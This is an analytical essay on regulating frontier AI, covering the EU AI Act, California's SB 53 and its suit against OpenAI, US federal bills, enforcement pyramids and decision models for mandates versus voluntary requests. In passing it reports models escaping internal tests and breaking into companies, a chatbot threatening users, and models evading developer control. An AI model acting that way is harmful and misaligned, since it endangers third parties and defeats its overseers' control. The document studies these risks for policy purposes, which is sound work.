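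One weakness of the EU duties is that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, and Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists therefore doubt whether the Act covers such incidents. A Commission official has argued that it can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The meaning of "serious incident" is also disputed. The Act's definition was written with finished AI systems in mind, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that regulators should interpret it according to its purpose, so that it covers models too.

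The developer does most of the assessing under these rules. Compulsory outside testing removes some of the obvious bias, but it requires testers with enough skill, time and access, and a test achieves little if its result has no consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI cannot block a release, and the developer can go ahead without a result if CAISI misses its deadline. If CAISI could complete eight evaluations a year and developers released twelve models, four would reach the public without a finished test, and developers could release the other eight whatever CAISI found.

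Who employs the testers also matters. California has passed two laws to build up a private testing industry. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. That seems right for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, where security agencies already know much that private auditors do not. But a government that wants its own country's companies to lead in AI may not be an impartial tester either.

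### Permission, stop orders and bans

A permission rule and a stop order may rely on the same test, but a permission rule requires the developer to show that a model with hacking abilities is safe enough to release, while a stop order requires officials to show that it is too dangerous. If the test is inconclusive, the developer can't release the model under a permission rule, but can sell it if officials need a stop order to prevent that. Tests of new abilities are often inconclusive, so who has the burden of proof can matter more than where lawmakers set the limit.

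Both rules need more accurate tests than a disclosure duty does. As an invented example, suppose 10 of every 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models but also fails 10% of the safe ones. It will fail 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about 70% of the models that fail are safe. If the developer of a failed model only has to publish the result and run a second test, these mistakes do little harm. If failing means a permanent ban, the government will ban 19 safe models to stop 8 dangerous ones, and 2 dangerous ones will still pass. That may be worth it if the harm is catastrophic. Otherwise, it is better to use a crude test to decide which models to examine more closely.

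Some bans are much easier to apply. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and victims can complain to regulators or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Officials can judge such a system by its output instead of forecasting a disaster, and hardly anyone would argue that the prohibited use has benefits worth keeping.

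At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes a summary of their bill, which defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or that are capable of dominating humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. It is unclear whether a model matches human performance if it can prove theorems that no mathematician could but makes mistakes that a child would not. Because the ban covers development as well as use, officials would also need to predict what a training run will produce before it finishes. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. This measure is simpler because officials would need to define "advanced" but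 wouldn't have to predict which systems will be superintelligent.

### The enforcement pyramid

Once a duty is law, officials still have to decide how strictly to enforce it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid. Officials start at the wide base, where most cases end, by trying to persuade a company to comply. If it does not respond, they move up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. When the company starts to cooperate, they move back down.

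Mild enforcement works in this scheme because the regulator can escalate to severe sanctions. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a developer $40 million. If the regulator can impose at most a $1 million fine, the developer can safely ignore a warning letter. Now suppose the regulator can also suspend the model, which would cost the developer $500 million. If the developer sees a 10% chance that defiance will lead to suspension, it expects to lose $50 million by defying the regulator. That is more than it would save by skipping the test, so a warning letter is enough to make it comply.

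Intermediate sanctions are just as important. A regulator that can only suspend a developer is unlikely to do so over a missed deadline, and the developer knows that. If the developer puts the chance of suspension at 1%, its expected loss is only $5 million, and it ignores the letter again. Starting with milder measures also helps with AI because officials depend on companies for much of their information, and a company that expects to be treated as a criminal from the first meeting will probably volunteer less.

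The pyramid resembles the sequence reading of the Nuffield ladder in that officials normally try the milder response first, but lawmakers enact the duty and all the sanctions before anyone sends the first warning. If a warning fails, the regulator can so move up the pyramid straight away, whereas a government may need two years to pass a law after a voluntary pledge fails. Someone who accepts the justification reading for choosing laws can therefore still favour gentle first steps in enforcing them.

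The EU has most of these enforcement steps. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose AI since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Companies risk fines for incorrect or misleading answers, and if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. More severe steps include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*; 3% would be €1.5 billion for a developer with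 a turnover of €50 billion.

At the top of the enforcement pyramid, the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed to this power in September, after the break-ins, but stressed that it was for extreme cases. This is much as Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend, with regulators making the severest sanctions visible while mostly using milder ones. Hardwareluxx reported that by October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information but had found no breach and imposed no penalty. In early December, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* still treated these requests as the main enforcement event. There is no evidence yet of how companies would respond to a serious sanction.

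California's SB 53 provides for mild sanctions but hardly any severe ones. A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a company could easily treat it as a cost of doing business. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has turned to older laws for stronger sanctions. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued it on 16 November, arguing that its testing practices are a public nuisance and break the state's unfair competition law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites Bonta's office as saying that OpenAI had not answered the state's detailed questions. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*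 (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

The suit shows that a government with a weak AI statute can still act. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a proper pyramid, because developers can't know in advance what a court will consider a public nuisance, and a ruling may take years. Two days later, Newsom's expert group published recommendations that would fill in the missing steps, though none is law yet. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent tests throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input.

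Enforcement pyramids have limits that better drafting cannot remove. Officials can only respond to breaches they detect. The threat of suspension is also weaker when hospitals, banks and government departments rely on the model, because switching it off would hurt them as well as the developer.

### The 2026 proposals in Washington

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. They differ most in what would let the government stop a model and who would decide.

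| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | When a court would normally hear the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary | After the order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Before the order |
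| Amodei's November principles | Unacceptable risk, or abilities above a threshold without matching safety improvements | A regulator | After the order |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Congress, in advance | When the government enforces the ban |

The last column follows from ordinary US law, which usually lets a company challenge an agency's order in court once the agency has issued it. A statute could speed up or restrict such challenges.

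The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four cosponsors, would require developers to undergo audits and assessments that depend on their revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce would license the independent organisations that assess them, and a company that ignored a suspension could face civil or criminal penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a working method of shutting them down. This duty is modest compared with a ban, but a suspension order would have little effect if the developer had no quick way to comply.

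Anthropic's draft bill became public in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. After a report, only a judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC could suspend the model, and the draft would bar every other department from doing so. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that last provision, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

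Requiring a judge's approval protects a developer from an official who acts out of politics or panic. It also takes time, and a judge may hesitate to overrule a company's engineers on a technical question. Alternatively, the law could let the commerce secretary suspend a model for a few days on their own authority, with a judge's approval needed for anything longer. Police powers of arrest work roughly like this in many countries, and the arrangement would suit a danger that could spread within hours.

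The word "imminent" may matter more than who decides. Suppose the hacking model has a 10% chance of causing a $10 billion attack, but attackers would need six months to learn to use it. The possible damage is ten times Anthropic's threshold, yet a judge could reasonably find that the danger is not imminent. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. SB 53 uses nearly the same figures, $1 billion and 50 people, but only to define the risks that developers must plan for. A threshold may be far too high for deciding when to act even if it works well for deciding what to write a report about.

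Dario Amodei's November proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is stricter than Anthropic's draft, which became public six weeks earlier. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the rules would apply only to frontier companies. These companies would have to assess risk when they start training a model or using it internally, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Evaluators inside each company would have access similar to an employee's, modelled on bank supervision.

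The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. If a developer finishes such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would halve the time each one can be used to build its successor. The developer could still use the previous model during the wait, so progress would slow by much less than half. As under Gan's common rule, no US frontier developer would fall behind the others by obeying. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

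Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future (Common Dreams, 2026).

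Case-by-case approval has a further weakness even if the risk estimates are good, because the risks add up. If an agency approves any model with no more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, thirty approvals could carry a combined risk of about 26%. A regulator could instead cap the total risk from all models over a given period and refuse further approvals once the cap was reached. This would force developers to compete to show that their models are safe, since each would want its model to fit under the cap. The cap would still depend on estimates of each model's risk. If Westover and Sheffield are right about how poor those estimates are, the regulator would have to assume the worst about any model it did not understand, and the cap would work much like a pause.

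### Objections to mandates

Amodei was once more cautious about legislation. Amodei wrote in another essay that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form AI's risks would take or how to test for them. Rules written then might have created pointless paperwork. The opposite danger, that officials understand a technology only once it is no longer easy to manage, is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Quartz (2026) reports that by June 2026 Amodei had concluded it was time to go beyond transparency to binding rules.

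Governments' lack of information is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against requiring disclosure and testing, which are how governments get information. The argument is also weaker now that models have broken into real companies. It still supports letting agencies update thresholds as they learn, without waiting for lawmakers to amend the statute each time.

A second worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Westover and Sheffield fear that under Amodei's plan companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 before it passed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls Amodei's essay very good but wants to judge Anthropic by its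 lobbying. He points out that the only federal bill the company has promoted is its own October draft, which would override some state laws and let the government block models only in extreme cases.

Amodei's essay answers part of this. It proposes that Congress set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and that companies remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they comply with every rule. Official approval would then be worth less to a careless company, because the company could not use it as a defence in court. Bullock's complaint is about whether Anthropic will support such a bill when one exists, which only Anthropic's actions can show. The risk of capture is also a reason to prefer some mandates to others, because a company will find it harder to influence published test results or a fixed waiting period than an agency's private judgement that its risks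 are acceptable.

Mandates also tend to burden small companies most. A $5 million audit costs 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. All the main proposals try to reduce this burden. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, the FRONTIER Act scales its requirements, and Amodei would exempt everyone outside the frontier. Like SB 1047's cost threshold, these exemptions could miss a cheaply trained model that is good at hacking. For a small company with such a model, free government testing would be better than an exemption or a $5 million audit.

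The most politically powerful objection to strict rules in the United States is that they would let China catch up. President Trump has used it to argue for lighter regulation. InfoCom reports that Amodei's reply is to pair domestic rules with tighter controls on China, which would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft. A larger lead would give American companies time to be careful. thezvi agrees and thinks the lead is already big enough to make the objection fairly weak.

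The objection matters more for some mandates than for others. Disclosure and testing take developers little time. A country with a year's lead could wait 90 days and stay ahead, though perhaps not for every new model if its rivals never waited. A permanent ban in one country would eventually use up any lead. Supporters of the Sanders–Casar ban therefore need either an agreement that includes China or some other way to stop Chinese developers from building what American ones may not. Opponents of the ban need to explain why it would be better for an American company than a Chinese one to build a system that nobody can control.

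## How urgency changes the choice

A government that could justify a legal duty may still prefer to ask developers for the same thing first, because they may agree and make the duty unnecessary. But officials need time to find out whether the request has worked, and an attack may happen in the meantime. The choice is urgent when the expected harm from waiting is serious. Even if the danger is large, the choice is not urgent when officials can learn within days whether developers are complying.

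### Asking first

A simple decision model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a mild measure, such as a request to delay releases, works with probability q, and officials need t months to learn whether it has worked. Each month without an effective measure, a harm of size L occurs with probability h. A mandate works immediately, but its total burden, including lost products, paperwork and restricted liberty, exceeds that of the mild measure by M.

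Imposing the mandate now costs M for certain. Starting with the mild measure costs nothing extra if it works. If it fails, society runs the risk for t months, at an expected cost of h × t × L, and then pays M anyway. The mild start is therefore better when (1 − q) × (h × t × L + M) is less than M, which simplifies to:

(1 − q) × h × t × L < q × M

The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected saving from not needing the mandate. If q is 0.5, h is 0.5% and t is 12 months, starting mild is better only if L is below about 17 times M. If officials can learn the answer in 3 months, that limit rises to about 67 times M.

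Suppose the hacking model could cause a $10 billion attack and a mandate would cost $200 million more than a request, so that L is 50 times M. With a 12-month wait, asking first costs $400 million on average, twice as much as the mandate. With a 3-month wait it costs $175 million, so the government should ask first. The two options cost the same with a 4-month wait. A monitoring programme that shortened the wait from 12 months to 3 would be worth up to $25 million, because asking first would then cost that much less than the mandate.

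A higher chance of success has the same effect as faster evidence. If q is 0.8 and the wait is 12 months, a government still does better by asking first as long as L is below 67 times M. If q is 0.2, the limit drops to about 4 times M. Judging by the record of the White House and Seoul pledges, q seems fairly high for requests to publish a document and much lower for requests to hold back a profitable model.

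For the largest harms, even the largest realistic speed-up may not be enough. If a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 0.01% chance of happening each month, a mandate costs $200 million, and a request has an even chance of working, officials would have to learn within two months whether the request had worked. Few companies finish testing a frontier model in that time, let alone show a pattern of compliance.

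### When the mandate fails or can be lifted

The model favours the mandate because it assumes that a mandate removes all the risk. If a mandate removes only half the risk, perhaps because some developers move abroad, starting it early prevents only half as much harm. The limits then double, to about 33 times M for a 12-month wait and 133 times M for a 3-month wait, provided the government keeps the mild measure in place alongside the mandate. Doubt about whether a mandate will work is therefore a reason to try the mild measure first, even when the risk is urgent.

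The model also treats the mandate's full cost as lost for good, which overstates the cost of a mandate that officials can lift. Suppose the $200 million is spread evenly over five years, or about $3.3 million a month, and the evidence takes 3 months to arrive. A government that imposes the mandate at once and lifts it after 3 months if it proves unnecessary pays $10 million half the time and $200 million the other half, an average of $105 million. On the same monthly accounting, asking first costs $170 million, which is less than a permanent mandate but more than one that officials can lift.

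If a mandate can be removed later, the length of the wait doesn't affect whether the government should act first. It should do so whenever the expected harm of a month without the mandate, (1 − q) × h × L, is greater than the mandate's cost for that month. Here the expected harm is $25 million and the cost is $3.3 million.

This argument has two weak points. If most of the cost comes at the start, as it does when developers have to build secure testing facilities, lifting the mandate saves little. Officials also have to learn whether they need the mandate while it is in force, but developers who obey a legal duty reveal very little about what they would have done if asked. Evidence about the danger itself is easier to collect under a mandate. For example, tests might show that the model is less useful to attackers than officials feared.

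### Irreversibility on both sides

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that when better information is on its way, the loss of future options should count against an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher's example was the development of a natural area. Preserving the area lets a planner develop it later, whereas development cannot be undone if the planner then learns that the area was worth more untouched. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

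The same reasoning applies to releasing open weights. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being safe, and releasing it would bring $1 billion in benefits if it is safe and cause a $3 billion loss if it is not. The expected value of releasing it now is $200 million. But if six months of testing, at a cost of $100 million, would show whether the model is safe, the developer could release it only if it is. The expected value of waiting would then be $700 million, which is $500 million more than releasing now. If the developer would learn nothing from the tests, waiting would only waste the $100 million.

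Restrictions can be hard to undo as well. A country that loses its lead in AI may not regain it, and repealing a delay does not help a patient who died waiting for a medical tool. Rules also create groups that benefit from keeping them, such as auditors who earn fees from them and large companies that can comply more easily than their rivals. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to reverse. This supports a short delay before releasing open weights, but it is a much weaker reason to delay a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it.

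Waiting can also make the mandate itself more expensive. Part of the dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is that this cost rises as people come to depend on a technology. If hospitals and banks built their work around the hacking model during a 12-month trial of voluntary restraint, the cost of a mandate might rise from $200 million to $400 million, which would raise the average cost of asking first from $400 million to $500 million. Collingridge sensibly advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, but this does not settle what to do when both action and delay are hard to reverse.

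Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024), use related reasoning to argue for slower adoption. In their model, a new technology makes every sector that adopts it grow faster, but it may prove harmful, and some sectors cannot then go back to the old one. It is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as society learns about the danger and becomes more confident that the technology is safe. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage.

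That conclusion depends heavily on how society learns about AI's harms. Joshua Gans argued in 2025 that if society learns about them mainly by using AI, faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if adoption is reversible. Each argument could be right about different harms. Regulators may have to watch customers use a chatbot to learn how it misleads them, but they can test in a sealed laboratory whether a model breaks into computers.

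Regulators may not know how a developer learns. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that performs best when the learning process is the worst one for the regulator. They arrive at a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation, which resembles a regulatory sandbox, where a government lets companies try out a product on a small scale. The rule is reassuringly simple, but a regulator with good information about how developers learn could probably do better on average.

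### What a delay buys

Slowing development helps only if someone uses the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when a regulator can promise to limit both the danger and the delay. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The figures are illustrative because they again rest on the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff period and 75% chance of catastrophe.

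The first promise caps the monthly hazard at about 1.6% for each of three frontier companies. The second is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival country might otherwise take the lead. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety knowledge would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgements, a developer that put all its compute into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total.

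The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's fitted figure, even 30 months of safety research alone would be too short, and no rule can meet both promises. If it is at least 69% as productive, the developer can meet both by spending a year on safety research alone and then following its original development path a year late. Compute will have quadrupled by then, so capability research that would have taken half of the developer's compute will take only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety.

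At the 69% level, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services and receive no service until the takeoff period ends. A regulator with evidence that the productivity of safety research is at least as high as the fitted figure could keep both promises with a loss of 4.1%. Better evidence therefore greatly reduces this loss, although the plan with the smallest loss also leaves an 8% risk.

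Delay can increase the danger. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows capability research enough to lengthen the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. A 21-month lag on the models a developer may use for capability research, a much longer version of the wait in Amodei's proposal, raises it by 16.8 points. Anyone who wants to slow AI down because making it safe is urgent therefore needs a reason to think safety research will work.

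### The speed of AI and the speed of law

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023 and 6.5 months over the longer period it had measured.

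The table compares these rates with the time three AI laws took from proposal to entry into force. For New York, the end point is the date the main duties are due to begin. The last two columns show how much time horizons would grow while a government passed a similar law at the same speed.

| Law | Time taken | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 6.5 months |
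|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 12 months | 10-fold | 4-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | 22 months | 69-fold | 10-fold |
| EU AI Act | 39 months | 1,800-fold | 64-fold |

The larger figures extend a trend much too far to be forecasts. But even at the slower rate, a law can end up applying to models very different from those its drafters had in mind. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and officials could not enforce them until two years after the Act entered into force.

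Governments move much faster once they have the power to act. The Commission sent its first requests for information within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Most of the delay came from passing the law and waiting for those powers to take effect.

Time horizons may also exaggerate how fast AI is improving. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with clear right answers overstate what models can do in ordinary, messy work, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this some support. In October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas METR's tests gave the best public models time horizons of up to 27 hours. But the share was 23% in March, so success on real work doubled in seven months, which is still faster than any of the three laws.

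Doubling a time horizon does not double the danger. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. For example, they expect clinical trials to hold back new medicines even if AI discovers drugs much faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the opposing view that advanced systems might adapt to organisations and solve their own deployment problems, in which case the slow spread of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

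If Kapoor and colleagues are right, some choices are less urgent than the time horizons suggest. Mass job losses require employers to reorganise, which takes years and gives lawmakers time to see whether a mild measure works. But a small group of attackers can start using the hacking model in an afternoon, while the hospitals and utilities that must repair their software are slowed by budgets, old systems and approval procedures. Slow institutions therefore delay harms that need their cooperation, such as job losses, but they also delay defences against attacks. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected protection, and accept that slowing change can buy valuable time.

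### How much evidence to require

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen coauthors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that policies that commit society heavily should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. Governor Newsom had used similar reasoning to veto SB 1047 that year. In the decision model, a policy that commits society heavily has a large M, so officials should have good reason to think that h × L is large before they adopt it.

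Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard can stop governments from collecting the evidence it calls for. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and companies that regulation would affect fund much of the research. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They also point out that the 2024 article did not disclose five of its authors' ties to companies. Those undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

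Casper and colleagues' most important point concerns harms that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and they note that these successes led engineers to neglect warnings. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, there would be a 39% chance of nine safe flights in a row.

The same calculation gives a worse result for rare catastrophes. If a harm has a 0.5% chance of striking each month, a year will pass without it 94% of the time, so one such year is hardly any evidence of safety. It would take about fifty years without the harm to reject a 0.5% monthly risk at the usual 5% significance level. A government that waits for a record of harm will learn almost nothing about the risk until the harm occurs. To act earlier, it has to rely on laboratory tests, near misses and forecasts, whose relevance experts dispute.

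The two sides have since moved closer. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, say that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that expert disagreement about a risk can prompt policymakers to generate evidence faster. Casper and colleagues would make the search for evidence the first aim of regulation and list 15 goals for it. Both positions support requiring disclosure even when the evidence of risk is fairly weak, because disclosure places little burden on companies and officials learn from it. Newsom's record fits this pattern, since he signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047.

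They still don't settle the harder case, where the evidence is weak, the possible harm is enormous and only a costly mandate would prevent it. A uniformly high standard of evidence is a mistake there, because the decision model implies that officials should need less evidence as L rises relative to M. A 1% chance of a catastrophe may therefore justify a measure that a 30% chance of a nuisance would not. But people can also invent enormous harms to justify almost any policy, so officials can reasonably ask for a specific account of how the harm would come about and for tests that could prove the account wrong.

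### Triggers, expiry dates and disclosure

Lawmakers can avoid some of the delay by passing a mandate now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Suppose officials can learn in 3 months whether developers of models like the hacking model have complied with a request, but passing a law takes another 12 months. In the earlier example, the average cost of asking first then rises from $175 million to $475 million, because society is exposed for 15 months when the request fails. If lawmakers have already passed the conditional mandate when the danger arrives, the average cost stays at $175 million.

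A mandate triggered by harm will usually take effect too late. California's reporting threshold did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, so a mandate with the same trigger would not have taken effect. A mandate triggered by capability can start earlier, but the trigger has to leave officials time to prepare. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 400 hours and the mandate takes effect at 100 hours. Officials would have about 13 months to set up testing if horizons double every 6.5 months, but only about 7 months if they double every 3.6 months. If officials need 9 months, the trigger would have to be near 70 hours at the faster rate.

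Early triggers cause more false alarms, so the first trigger should lead only to a temporary hold and a closer examination, with longer restrictions for models that fail again. The law would also have to specify who decides whether the trigger has been met.

Expiry dates are meant to prevent a mandate from outlasting the reasons for it. If a rule lapses after two years unless lawmakers renew it, those who want to keep it have to justify it. In practice, renewal may depend more on politics than on evidence. Congress let the US ban on many semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004, but it made permanent most of the temporary surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act. For emergency powers that a government might abuse, being made permanent is the more worrying outcome.

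Developers can also plan around a fixed expiry date. During a two-year restriction, a company could stockpile chips and unreleased models, then move very quickly once the restriction ended. Gan cites a similar warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by phasing the rule out or by ending it when developers meet a stated safety condition, though the rule would become permanent if nobody could meet that condition.

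Disclosure duties shorten the wait to find out whether a request has worked. If developers had to show officials immediately whether they were complying, the government in the example would pay for the mandate only in the half of cases where the request failed. Its average cost would be $100 million, compared with $200 million if officials imposed the mandate without knowing. The information is valuable only because it could change the decision, so a duty should cover the facts officials would act on, such as release plans, test results and how well safety measures work in stronger models.

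Voluntary disclosure leaves out much of the evidence on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could speed up other AI developers.

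That may well be a sound reason not to publish the details, but a law could still require developers to give them to a government agency in confidence and publish only the main indicators. OpenAI already supports compulsory public reporting on how much AI is accelerating AI development. An agency with the full evidence could also decide when a trigger had been met or whether an expiring rule was still needed, though outsiders would have to trust its judgement about facts they could not see.

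## Arguments for and against intermediate coercion in emergencies

If lawmakers have not passed a conditional mandate by the time a danger appears, officials will probably press the developer with the powers they already have. They can withhold a contract, raise a fee, refuse a permit or call the chief executive. This is intermediate coercion, which goes beyond an offer the developer can freely turn down but does not make refusal illegal.

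| Kind of pressure | Public health example | Example for the hacking model | What refusal costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld benefit | Australia denies some family payments to parents who refuse vaccines | The government stops a research grant until the developer agrees to delay | Money it had counted on |
| Penal charge | A tax on antibiotics for mild infections | A fee of $50 million for each month of testing skipped | Money it already has |
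| Conditional access | A health pass for entering restaurants | Only developers that finish the tests may sell to hospitals and banks | Part of its market |
| Request backed by an unstated threat | An inspector asks a bar to close early while its licence is up for renewal | An official asks for a delay while deciding on the developer's export licence | Unknown, because the official has not said |

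Intermediate coercive measures can be harsher than a mandate with a small fine. Calling them coercive does not settle whether they are wrong. Johnson, Abdool Karim and Silva (2026), in *Beyond Good and Bad*, use "coercion" only to describe how a measure works. In their view, whether a measure is morally acceptable depends on other things, such as whether it protects health and is just.

### The case for pressure

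The most familiar argument starts from Mill's harm principle, which says that a government may restrict people against their will only to prevent harm to others:

1. A government may restrict an action that puts other people at serious risk.
2. Releasing the hacking model before software owners have made repairs puts them at serious risk.
3. If pressure would reduce the risk enough, it is better than a ban because it restricts the developer less.
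4. The government may therefore press the developer to wait.

A developer could challenge premise 2 because attackers, not the developer, would do the harm. Mill discussed a similar case, the sale of poisons, which have both innocent and criminal uses. He opposed a ban but accepted warning labels and a register in which the seller recorded each buyer's name and purpose. Selling the hacking model only to customers who identify themselves would closely resemble such a register. A register works only if the seller controls each sale, so it would not restrict access to models with open weights.

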